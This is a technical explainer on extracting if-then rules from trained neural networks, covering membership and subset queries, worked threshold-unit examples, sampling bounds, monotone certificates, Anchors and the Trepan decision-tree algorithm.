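# Membership and subset queries for extracting rules from trained neural networks

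## Rules, trained networks and the two kinds of question

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network in if-then statements that a person can read. A neural network is a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes, such as tissue samples into benign and malignant or loan applications into good and bad risks. Training produces a long list of numbers, from which a reader can learn almost nothing about which inputs end up in which class. An extracted rule describes part of this sorting in the form "if the input meets condition A, the network outputs class C".

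There are two ways to question a network about such a rule. A membership query asks which class the network gives to one input. A subset query asks whether the network gives the rule's class to every input that meets the rule's condition. Anyone who can run the network can answer a membership query, but the answer covers only that input. A yes to a subset query establishes that the rule has no exceptions, but getting that answer usually requires analyzing the network's weights.

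Rule extraction from neural networks is older than the current interest in explaining AI systems. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and traces the first method to 1988. Many more methods followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has recovered in recent years. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) counts 132 extraction methods for networks and other opaque models.

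### Why people wanted rules

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, listed several uses for a readable description. Doctors want to know how a diagnostic system reaches its decisions before they trust it. Scientists may use the rules to find a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, and engineers may use them to find better ways to represent the inputs. Towell and Shavlik had made the point about trust earlier, and added that people find it hard to apply what an unexplained network has learned to a related problem.

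Craven argued that networks predict better than readable models, such as decision trees, on some problems. For those problems, one must either train a readable model from the start and lose accuracy, or train a network and translate it afterwards.

The argument has changed little since. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rule sets that imitate networks trained on medical data. They contrast their rules with LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that explain one decision at a time. They argue that a clinician needs rules that auditors can inspect and that stay the same across the whole patient population.

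### What a feed-forward network computes

Most of this work concerns feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in one direction through layers of simple units. The first layer holds the input. Each yes-or-no feature has one input unit, set to 1 for true and 0 for false. The last layer gives the output, and any layers in between are called hidden layers.

Every unit after the input layer does the same small calculation. It multiplies the activation (the current value) of each unit that feeds it by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

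net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + bias

It then passes this sum through a transfer function to get its own activation. A threshold function gives 1 if the sum is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), is a smooth version of the threshold with values between 0 and 1. Many newer networks use the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0.

The last step turns activations into a class. With a single logistic output unit, the usual decision threshold is 0.5, which the activation exceeds exactly when the sum is above 0. With one output unit per class, the predicted class is the one whose unit has the highest activation. A rule describes the network together with this last step, so the same rules hold for two networks that make the same decisions, even if their activations differ.

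This arithmetic is simple, but there is a lot of it. The networks in *NeuroRule* are small, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and two outputs, yet one with 30 inputs has 1,554 weights and biases. Craven also points out that hidden units combine features, so the effect of one feature on the output can depend on the values of others. Concepts that a person would recognise are often spread over many hidden units, each of which contributes to several concepts.

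### Rules and how to judge them

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is an input, N(x) is the network's output for x, φ is a condition on the input alone and ψ is a condition on the output alone. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, ψ is usually "the class is C". A rule is valid if it holds for every possible x, so a single counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies φ but not ψ, makes it invalid.

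The inputs that meet a rule's condition form its region. If there are n yes-or-no features and the condition fixes k of them, the region contains 2^(n−k) inputs. If the features are numbers and the condition gives a range for each, the region is a box containing infinitely many points. Wurm also considers "oblique" conditions such as x₁ + 2x₂ = 3, whose boundaries run at an angle to the axes.

A valid rule may be narrower than necessary, because adding a test to a valid rule leaves it valid but makes it cover fewer inputs. The rules worth having are therefore the maximally general ones, which stop being valid if any part of the condition is dropped. In logic, the condition of such a rule is called a prime implicant.

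Some conditions are clumsy to write as tests joined by "and". An m-of-n rule has a condition that holds when at least m of n listed tests are met. Craven's example is 2-of-{x₁, not x₂, x₃}, which is short for (x₁ and not x₂) or (x₁ and x₃) or (not x₂ and x₃). A 5-of-10 condition replaces 252 conjunctions of five tests each.

Two further measures describe how much of the network the rules capture. Coverage is the share of inputs that fall in a rule's region. Some authors count over the whole input space, others over a set of data. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a paper on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, counts the fraction of test nodes on which each rule fires. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call a similar ratio "completeness".

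Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules and the network agree. It differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the true answers. Faithful rules repeat the network's mistakes. Ciatto and colleagues include high fidelity in their definition of extraction, and Kodavanti and colleagues use agreement with the network as the score that guides their search.

Fidelity is measured on a particular set of inputs, which limits what it can establish. On Cora, a standard benchmark of scientific papers linked by citations, the graph paper's new method reaches 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an earlier method reaches 78.6% with 318. This is a clear improvement on the test nodes, but it does not prove any single rule, and the paper states that its rules for the whole network have no such proof.

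### Membership, subset and equivalence queries

The names of the queries come from learning theory. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner who tries to identify an unknown set L* by asking questions of an oracle, the term for whatever answers them. Three of her query types matter most for rule extraction.

| Query | The learner submits | The answer is yes if | After a no, the oracle returns |
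|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | one element x | x is in L* | nothing further |
| Subset | a set L | every element of L is in L* | an element of L that is not in L* |
| Equivalence | a set L | L and L* are the same set | an element of one set that is not in the other |

The elements that the oracle returns are called counterexamples. Angluin lets the oracle return any counterexample, so a learning method has to succeed whichever one it receives. She also studies restricted versions of the queries, in which the oracle answers only yes or no. In practice, a counterexample is more useful than a bare no because it shows that a rule is wrong and also gives an input from which to start repairing it.

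Her example is from poker, where L* is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. A membership query presents one pair, say a hand with two twos against a hand with two jacks, and the answer is no. An equivalence query presents a description, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The answer is again no, and the same pair of hands can serve as the counterexample, because it fits the description but the first hand loses. Another possible counterexample is a queen-high hand against a jack-high hand, because the first hand wins but the pair doesn't fit the description. A subset query could never return this second counterexample, because it returns only pairs that fit the description.

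To apply the definitions to a network, let L* be the set of inputs that the network puts in class C, and let L be the region covered by a rule that predicts C. The subset query on L then tests exactly whether the rule is valid. An equivalence query also checks that the description covers every input of class C, so it tests a complete set of rules rather than a single rule.

A membership query is a special case of a subset query. If a region contains only the input x, asking whether the region is a subset of L* is the same as asking whether x is in L*. Any counterexample would be x itself, so it would add no information. Angluin generally requires the learner to submit sets that the chosen language of descriptions can express, so this reduction needs a language that can describe a single input. With yes-or-no features, a condition that fixes the value of every feature does this.

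Conversely, one can answer a subset query over a finite region by asking a membership query for each input in the region. The answer is no as soon as one label differs from C, but confirming a yes requires checking every input.

Which kind of question is easier to answer depends on whether a human expert or a trained network answers it. Angluin had human experts in mind, and she noted that a learning program might struggle to invent complete cases, such as simulated X-rays of tumours, for an expert to classify. Questions about whole categories might suit an expert better. A trained network, by contrast, can label as many complete inputs as needed, each in one pass, but has no built-in way to answer questions about a whole category. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik used these easily obtained labels to treat rule extraction as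 a learning problem instead of a search through candidate rules. Craven's later algorithm Trepan builds a decision tree from membership queries alone.

### A network with one unit

Craven's thesis contains an example small enough to do by hand. Five yes-or-no features, x₁ to x₅, feed a single output unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The output is 1 when the sum is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The candidate rule is:

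if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then the output is 1.

The condition fixes three features and leaves x₃ and x₄ free, so the region has four inputs. The fixed part of the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Membership queries settle the rule with four labels:

| x₃ | x₄ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

All four outputs are 1, so the rule is valid.

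The other way is to look for the worst case. Each free feature adds either 0 or its weight to the sum. To make the sum as low as possible, set every free feature with a positive weight to 0 and every free feature with a negative weight to 1. Here that means x₃ = 0, while x₄ makes no difference. The lowest possible sum is 1, which is above 0, and one calculation has answered the subset query. (Craven's text gives 6 as the most that the free features can add. The weights give 4, and the rule is valid either way.)

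Dropping "not x₅" from the condition leaves x₅ free. Its weight is negative, so the worst case sets it to 1, and the sum now ranges from −3 to 5. The shorter rule is therefore not valid. A counterexample has x₁, x₂ and x₅ true and x₃ false, which gives a sum of 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3 and an output of 0. Dropping x₂ instead lets the sum fall to −3, and dropping x₁ lets it fall to −5, so the original rule is maximally general.

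Craven lists two more such rules for this unit, with the conditions "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" and "x₁ and x₃ and not x₅". Of the 32 possible inputs, 8 give an output of 1, and the three rules together cover all 8. The single condition "x₁ and at least two of (x₂, x₃, not x₅)" can replace all three rules.

The same unit shows that fidelity is a poor guide to validity. A description that uses only the first rule and predicts 0 everywhere else agrees with the unit on 28 of the 32 inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%. Replacing that rule with the invalid one, "if x₁ and x₂, then the output is 1", gives the same fidelity. With the first rule, all four errors lie outside the rule's region, but with the invalid rule, two of the four lie inside it.

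With two free features, the two methods take about the same amount of work. With 30, exhaustive labelling takes 2³⁰ membership queries, a little over a billion, while the worst-case calculation has 30 more terms to add. If a free feature can take any value in a numeric range, no finite list of labels covers the region, but the worst-case calculation still works by using whichever end of the range is worse.

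### Why hidden layers make the worst case hard

The shortcut depends on having one layer of weights. Most useful networks have more, and researchers have responded in two ways.

Some methods extract rules for each unit separately. Craven illustrates this with a network of five inputs, three hidden units and one output. The output is 1 if any of the hidden units h₁, h₂ or h₃ is on. h₁ is on when x₁ and x₂ are true, h₂ when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and h₃ when x₅ is true. Substituting the rules for the hidden units into the rules for the output gives rules from inputs to output. Each unit is like the one-unit example, so the worst-case sum can be used at every step.

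Extracting rules one unit at a time assumes that hidden units are always either fully on or fully off, which can make the combined rule wrong even when each rule looks right for its own unit. Suppose a logistic hidden unit has a sum of 0.4. Its activation is about 0.6, which a unit-by-unit rule rounds up to 1. If the output unit gives it a weight of 4 and has a bias of −3, the rounded calculation gives 4 − 3 = 1 and predicts class 1. The real sum is about 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, so the network predicts the other class.

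Other methods look for rules that connect inputs directly to the output of the whole network. Craven calls these methods "global" and the unit-by-unit ones "local". Newer work can use these words differently. In the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, a global explanation covers the whole model and a local one covers a single decision. That review also uses two older terms from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995). "Pedagogical" methods use only the network's outputs, and "decompositional" ones extract rules from the units inside. A method can read the weights and still produce rules that describe the whole network, as validity interval analysis does in Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*.

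Answering a subset query about the whole network requires the worst case at the output, which hidden layers make harder to find. In the one-unit example, each free feature entered the sum once, and the sign of its weight showed which value was worse. With a hidden layer, the same feature can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. Which value is worse may then depend on the other features, so it is no longer possible to choose the values one at a time.

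An obvious repair is to work out the range of each hidden unit first and then treat those ranges as the inputs to the next layer, but this can make a class seem possible when no input produces it. Suppose a network has one yes-or-no feature x and two hidden threshold units, h₁, which is on when x is true, and h₂, which is on when x is false. The output unit gives each a weight of 1 and has a bias of −0.5. Exactly one hidden unit is on at any time, so the sum is always 0.5 and the network always outputs class 1. But taken separately, each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the worst case calculated from those ranges has both units off, which never happens. The sum in that case is −0.5, which wrongly suggests that class 0 is possible.

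Craven describes a rule test of this kind, which Gallant published in 1993. The test is sound, meaning it never accepts a rule that has an exception, because the calculated range always contains the true one. But it is incomplete, meaning it can fail to confirm a valid rule, because it treats the hidden units as independent when they all depend on the same inputs. In practice, the extracted rules are narrower than necessary. The tiny network always outputs class 1, so the correct description is one rule with no condition. The range calculation cannot confirm that rule, so the method produces two instead, "if x, then class 1" and "if not x, then class 1", which it can confirm because fixing x fixes both hidden units.

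## Testing a rule by labelling individual inputs

Suppose a rule says that a network assigns class C to every input with particular values for k of its n yes-or-no features. The other features can vary, so the rule covers 2^(n−k) inputs. Without further knowledge of the network, confirming the rule requires the network's label for every one of these inputs, because even if all but one are labelled C, the last could have a different label.

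Angluin used an argument of this kind for a learner who must identify one unknown string of n bits. An adversary answers no to every guess for as long as possible. Each answer rules out only one string, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries.

Labelling every possible input is practical for small networks. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler call this "full exploration" in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*. They feed the network every combination of inputs and write down one rule for each combination that switches an output on. The resulting list is usually as hard to read as the network, so most of their work goes into shortening it. They tested the shortening on a standard puzzle data set with ten yes-or-no variables, taking the labels from the data instead of a network. Of the 59,049 possible conditions, 13,689 gave valid rules, and four of those were enough to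 describe the whole data set.

With numeric features, no finite number of labels is enough to prove a rule, because the network could always output another class in a small patch between the labelled points. Ruling this out requires an assumption, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output at a labelled point is m above the decision threshold and changes by at most L per unit of distance, every input within m/L of that point gets the same class.

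### What a random sample establishes

If proof is too expensive, labels can still show that exceptions are rare. Let p be the exception rate, meaning the probability that a random input from the region gets a class other than C. The probability that N independent draws all get class C is (1 − p)^N. If p is at least ε, this is at most (1 − ε)^N. To keep the risk of missing such a high rate below δ, choose N so that

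(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(1 − ε) is negative. If none of the N labelled inputs is an exception to the rule, the exception rate is below ε with confidence 1 − δ.

| Exception rate to rule out (ε) | Labels at 95% confidence | Labels at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
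| one in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
| one in 2³⁰ | about 3.2 billion | about 4.9 billion |

The formula does not include the number of features or the size of the network, so 59 labels are as informative about a huge network as about a tiny one. Sampling needs very few labels to detect common exceptions, but as exceptions become rare the number grows in proportion to 1/ε, at about 3/ε labels for 95% confidence.

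The last row covers a single exception in a region with 30 free features. Sampling is a poor choice here, because labelling each of the 2³⁰ inputs once takes 1.07 billion labels and is certain to find the exception. Random draws need more labels because they often repeat inputs. Even without repeats, a 95% chance of finding the exception requires labelling 95% of the region.

"95% confidence" means that a rule with an exception rate of ε or more passes at most 5% of the time, not that a rule that passed has a 95% probability of being valid. The difference matters when testing many candidates, because about 50 out of 1,000 bad rules could pass by luck. Dividing δ by the number of rules fixes this. For 1,000 rules and ε = 0.05, each rule then needs only 194 labels instead of 59. The labels also have to be new, because a rule chosen to fit a set of labels will show no exception on them.

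Angluin used the same bound to replace equivalence queries with random examples, and Craven's Trepan uses a similar test to decide when to stop splitting a branch of its tree.

### The guarantee depends on where the inputs come from

A rule's exception rate depends on the distribution from which inputs are sampled. For example, the invalid rule from the one-unit example, "if x₁ and x₂, then the output is 1", fails for inputs in the region with x₅ true and x₃ false. If all combinations are equally likely, these exceptions make up a quarter of the region, and 59 labels will almost certainly include one. But if x₅ is true in only 2% of real cases, and x₃ is false in half of those, sampling from real cases gives an exception rate of 1%, and the rule passes the 59-label test 55% of the time.

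Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Sampling inputs like those the network will receive gives an estimate of how often the rule will mislead in ordinary use. It gives little information about unusual inputs, which matter if conditions change or if someone is looking for exceptions.

Sampling realistic inputs from a region is also hard. Holding the rule's features fixed and varying the others independently is simple, but it can produce combinations that never occur. *GANchors* (2019) found this problem in the image version of Anchors, a popular rule-finding method described below. The altered images did not resemble the model's training images, so *GANchors* used generative models to produce more realistic ones. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) similarly criticize an earlier rule-finding algorithm because its error guarantee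 holds only for uniformly random inputs, which they call a significant shortcoming.

### When one label settles the whole region

A few labels can prove a rule if the tester knows something about the network. The most useful case is a monotone network, in which raising a feature while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. This also works if raising some features never raises the output, as long as the tester knows each feature's direction.

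When a rule predicts class 1 for such a network, a single membership query can answer a subset query about the rule. The input to query is the worst corner of the rule's region, where every free feature is at whichever end of its range lowers the output. Every other input in the region has an output at least as high, so if the worst corner gets class 1, they all do. If it does not, it is a counterexample.

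The worst-case calculation for the one-unit example needed the weights, but here it is enough to know the direction of each input's effect. Since x₃ can only raise the output and x₄ has no effect, a single label of 1 for an input with x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ and x₅ false proves the rule "if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅, then the output is 1".

The argument can also apply to networks with hidden layers. The sign of a path from a feature to the output is the product of the signs of the weights along it. If all of a feature's paths have the same sign, and the transfer functions never decrease, the feature can move the output in only one direction. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier network with hidden units for "x is true" and "x is false", x has one positive and one negative path, yet the output never changes.

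*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to numeric features and more than two ordered classes. The method labels the lowest and highest corners of a box. Because the classifier is monotonic, if both corners get the same class, so does every point in the box, even if there are infinitely many.

Their example is a program that grades students. The final score is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project if that is higher. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more earns an A. One student has 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no project, and gets an A. The algorithm frees one feature at a time and labels the two corners:

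| Feature freed | Grade at lowest corner | Grade at highest corner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | keep fixed at 10 |
| Exam | E | A | keep fixed at 10 |
| Homework | A | A | leave free |
| Project | A | A | leave free |

The result is a proven rule that the grade is A if the quiz and exam marks are both 10. Finding it required eight labels, two for each feature, and did not require looking inside the program.

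Lehmann and colleagues also found extraction simpler in the monotone case. They label inputs in order of how many features are true and add a rule only when no shorter rule already covers the input. This gives the unique smallest set of rules, although the number of labels can still grow exponentially.

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, put an ordering on a network's inputs and used it to skip parts of the search. For networks they call regular, they proved that their algorithm extracts only valid rules and misses none. Networks that are not regular still contain regular subnetworks, so they extracted rules from each subnetwork and combined the results. The combined rules are still valid, but some may be missing. In an earlier report with the same main title, D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) acknowledged that they had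 to give up completeness for these networks.

The main limit of the worst-corner test is that labels alone cannot establish that a network is monotone. A single unlabelled input could violate monotonicity, just as it could be an exception to a rule. Monotonicity has to be established from the weights or guaranteed by the training method. Marques-Silva and colleagues cite several such training methods for neural networks.

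Knowing the directions of only some features still reduces the number of labels needed. If a region has 30 free yes-or-no features and 25 of them have known directions, the tester can set those 25 to their worst values and try every combination of the other five. This takes 32 labels instead of about a billion.

### How many labels it takes to find a valid rule

The tests above start from a given rule. Blanc and colleagues asked how many labels it takes to find one. Given an input x\*, the task is to find a small set of its features whose values alone determine the output. They call such a set a certificate, and its values in x\* form the condition of a valid rule that covers x\*. The certificate complexity k of a function is the smallest number such that every input has a certificate of at most k features.

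For monotone functions, an older method of Angluin's needs about n labels. It starts from a large certificate and drops each unnecessary feature. Blanc and colleagues showed that no method can do much better if each new input differs from an already labelled one by a single feature. Their own algorithm can change several features at once. It starts from an empty set, adds influential features, and needs on the order of k⁸ log n labels. This grows very slowly with n, but the factor k⁸ is large. For k = 2 and n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the algorithm needs about 2,560 labels, compared with 1,000 for Angluin's method.

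Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, removed that factor with a much simpler method based on binary search. Suppose a function of eight features outputs 1 exactly when x₂ and x₅ are both true, and x\* has all eight true. The algorithm knows neither fact about x₂ and x₅, and proceeds as follows:

1. Look for the smallest s such that the output is 1 when only features 1 to s are true. The labels for s = 4, 6 and 5 are 0, 1 and 1, so s = 5 and x₅ goes into the certificate.
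2. Keep x₅ true and search in the same way among features 1 to 4. The labels for s = 2 and s = 1 are 1 and 0, so x₂ goes in as well.
3. Label the input in which only x₂ and x₅ are true. The output is 1, and because this input is the worst corner of the region, the rule "if x₂ and x₅, then 1" is valid.

The binary search works because switching on more features can never turn a 1 back into a 0. The method needs at most about k(log₂ n + 1) labels, or 22 for k = 2 and n = 1,000. No method can beat this by more than a constant factor, because there are about n^k possible certificates and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain.

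Non-monotone functions are far more expensive. The bounds, without constant factors, are:

| What the method can use | Labels that are enough | Labels that may be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone function, changing one feature at a time | n | n |
| Monotone function, any inputs | k log n | k log n |
| Monotone function, random inputs only | – | 2^k + k log n |
| Any function, any inputs | 2^k · k log n | 2^k + k log n |

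Blanc and colleagues proved the lower bound for general functions using a function that is 1 only when k randomly chosen features have k randomly chosen values. Any one query returns 1 with probability 2^(−k), so a method will typically see only zeros until it has made around 2^k queries. The same exponential term applies to monotone functions when the inputs are random, which shows how much a tester gains by choosing which inputs to label.

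(Their proof of the upper bound for general functions appears to omit a factor. A random example can rule out a set of k features only if it matches x\* on all k of them, which happens 2^(−k) of the time. The argument as written supports 4^k · k log n.)

If a function's certificate complexity k is known, sampling can test whether a rule has any exceptions as well as bound its exception rate. Blanc and colleagues prove that a non-constant function with certificate complexity k takes each of its two values on at least 2^(−k) of all inputs. The same holds inside any region defined by fixing features, so an invalid rule must have an exception rate of at least 2^(−k) under uniform sampling. With k = 5, that is one in 32, and 95 random labels without an exception are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rule has no exceptions. However, nobody normally knows k for a trained network.

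Finding the shortest certificate for a particular input is harder still, even for monotone functions. The binary search finds a certificate from which no feature can be removed, but a different certificate may be shorter. Gupta and Manoj showed that if the shortest certificate has k of the n features, finding it can take half as many queries as there are sets of k features. For k = 15 and n = 30, that is about 78 million queries.

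### Anchors: estimating a rule's precision

Most networks are not known to be monotone or to have short certificates, so practical methods look for rules that usually hold. The best-known method is *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a rule that covers one chosen input and has high precision. Precision is the share of inputs in the rule's region, under a chosen distribution, to which the model gives the same class as the chosen input. This equals 1 minus the exception rate. The method needs only labels, so it works with any classifier.

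*MAnchors* (2025) describes the search:

1. List the tests that the chosen input passes, such as "education is high school or less" for a person or "the word *not* is present" for a sentence. Start with an empty condition.
2. Form a candidate rule from each unused test by adding it to the current condition.
3. For each candidate, generate random variations of the input that still meet the condition, label them with the model and estimate the precision.
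4. If any candidate reaches the required precision τ, return the one with the largest coverage. Otherwise keep the most precise candidate and go back to step 2.

Implementations can also keep several of the best candidates in each round, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains. Each added test shrinks the region, so coverage falls while precision tends to rise.

Step 3 uses most of the labels, so Anchors uses a bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, to avoid spending many of them on unpromising candidates. The algorithm chooses which candidate to sample next based on the results so far, and sampling stops once the estimates are reliable enough at confidence 1 − δ. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version by the same authors, used Hoeffding bounds, which put error margins on an average. With the simplest of these bounds, estimating one candidate's precision to within 5 percentage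 points at 95% confidence takes 738 labels. The earlier test needed only 59 because it rejects a rule at the first exception, whereas Anchors has to estimate how common exceptions are.

An anchor's measured precision again depends on the distribution of the sampled inputs. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard sampling for text replaces each word outside the anchor with probability ½. An anchor with 95% precision therefore holds for 95% of these altered sentences, but its precision on sentences that people write may be quite different.

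Exact checks show how far an anchor can be from a valid rule. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) tested anchors for boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees, with a program that searches the whole region for exceptions. The share of anchors with at least one exception was:

| Data set | Anchors with an exception |
|---|---|
| lending | 3.0% |
| adult (income) | 80.5% |
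| compas (reoffending) | 84.4% |
| recidivism | 99.4% |
| german (credit) | 99.7% |

The precision estimates could still be correct despite these figures. An anchor with a required precision of 95% may have exceptions in 5% of its region, and the exact check also counts exceptions at combinations of features that never occur in practice. But *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". For most of the anchors in four of the five data sets, such changes sometimes alter the model's prediction.

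*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found a problem with anchors that can be detected without an exact check. It repeated the original Anchors experiments on three data sets, generated anchors for all the validation inputs and looked for pairs that overlap but predict different classes. It found such pairs for every data set and model, though a user who reads one anchor at a time would not notice them. The model gives only one class to an input that meets both rules' conditions, so at least one rule in each pair has an exception.

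A theorem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows why a small tolerance can matter so much. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with precision below 1 rules out no behaviour, because a deep enough tree can behave in any way in the small remaining part of the region. An anchor with perfect precision is informative, and so is an imperfect one if the tree's depth has a known limit. As with certificate complexity, partial evidence is more informative when the model's complexity is limited.

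Anchors is still a common baseline, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, and much of the newer work tries to reduce the computation it needs. *MAnchors* speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs. *ReasonX* (2026) reads its rules from a decision tree that imitates the model, so it does not need to query the model for every explanation. In the paper's experiments, it was 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, and its rules had higher precision and coverage but were longer. Anchors always returns a rule, while *ReasonX* returns none when the tree is not confident enough about an input.

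*MiSS* (2026) compared its method with Anchors and three other rule-based tools on ten data sets. On the one about bank customers, its method had the highest precision (99.83%) and coverage (50.97%) but was slower than the others. Across all ten, no method was best in both quality and speed. The model in these tests was logistic regression, a single unit with a logistic transfer function, so anyone with access to its weights could have checked each rule exactly with the worst-case sum.

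For language models, even a single label can be uncertain. *RUBEN* (2026) looks for rules about systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model, such as "if the prompt contains documents 2 and 5, the answer is always malicious". With five documents in total, only eight combinations include both, so all of them are easy to label. But the model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and *RUBEN* warns that its rules may vary between runs as a result. If each combination gave a harmless answer 1% of the time, one pass over all eight would find no exceptions 92% of the time.

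## Trepan: a decision tree built from membership queries

Anchors produces one rule at a time. Trepan also relies on labels for single inputs, but it uses them to describe the whole network. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat the task as ordinary decision-tree learning, except that the learner can query the network for any number of labels.

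A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each internal node applies one test and sends the input down one of two branches, and each leaf at the bottom assigns a class. The tests on the path from the top (the root) to a leaf form the condition of a rule. Every input ends at exactly one leaf, so the rules cover the whole input space and can't contradict each other, unlike overlapping anchors, which sometimes do.

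### How the tree grows

The 1995 version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Label the training examples with the network. These labels now count as the truth, even where the network is wrong. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity).
3. Draw extra inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, and label them with the network.
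4. Find the single-feature test that best separates the classes, measured by gain ratio.
5. Try to improve it by extending it to an m-of-n test.
6. Split the leaf in two. A new leaf stays a leaf if it very probably holds only one class. Otherwise it becomes a candidate for step 2.
7. Stop when no candidates remain or the tree reaches a size limit.

In step 2, reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. Multiplying reach by (1 − fidelity) gives the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. A leaf with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02, while one with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 60% scores 0.04, so Trepan splits the second one first. Craven later compared this order with growing the tree one level at a time and found little difference in fidelity. The main benefit of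 Trepan's order is that the user can stop growing the tree at any size.

Step 3 addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learning, which divides a fixed set of examples among more and more nodes. With 435 examples, four even splits leave about 27 per node, which is too few to choose a good test. Trepan adds inputs at each node until it has a fixed minimum, 1,000 in the 1995 experiment.

The gain ratio in step 4 uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a set is. If a share p of the inputs belongs to class 1, the entropy is

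H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for a pure set and 1 for an even mixture. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two branches, weighted by their sizes. The gain ratio divides this by H(q), where q is the share of inputs that pass the test.

Step 5 adds one feature at a time to the list, and either keeps m the same or raises it by one. The one-unit network from the first section shows how this works. Its output is 1 for 8 of the 32 possible inputs. If all 32 are equally likely, the search goes through these tests:

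| Test | Inputs that pass | Of these, class 1 | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 16 | 8 | 0.311 |
| 2-of-{x₁, x₂} | 8 | 6 | 0.367 |
| 3-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃} | 4 | 4 | 0.540 |
| 3-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₅} | 10 | 8 | 0.654 |

No further addition improves the ratio. All 22 inputs that fail the last test belong to class 0, and splitting the other ten on x₁ separates the two classes completely. The tree describes the unit exactly with two internal nodes, while the smallest exact tree with single-feature tests has six.

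The version in Craven's thesis differs in some details. It uses plain information gain, keeps the two best candidates during the m-of-n search, and rejects additions that don't change the split significantly. It also sets some training data aside and returns whichever intermediate tree agrees best with the network on that data.

The number of labels stays manageable even with generous settings. The thesis allows 31 internal nodes and considers 10,000 inputs per node. A full tree has 63 nodes including leaves, so it needs at most about 630,000 labels. By comparison, one of the data sets describes DNA sequences of 57 bases, with four possible bases at each position, so there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs.

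### Where the extra inputs come from

Trepan uses the training data to model each feature separately. For a feature with a few possible values, it counts how often each value occurs. For a numeric feature, it places a small bell curve on every training value and adds the curves together. To create an input, it draws a value for each feature from these models. If the path to the node requires x₁ > 0.4, it draws x₁ only from values above 0.4.

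An m-of-n test on the path takes more work because there are several ways to satisfy it. Trepan picks from its n conditions at random, favouring the more probable ones, and makes them true until m of them hold. To keep this simple, it never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path.

This procedure slightly distorts the sample. In an example of Craven's, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, x₂ is true half the time, and the path requires x₁ > 0.4 and at least one of "x₁ < 0.6" and "x₂ is true". Given x₁ > 0.4, those two tests have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, so Trepan forces the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. Both tests then hold in 40% of the draws, when they should hold in 25%, although Craven states that the procedure gives the correct joint distribution.

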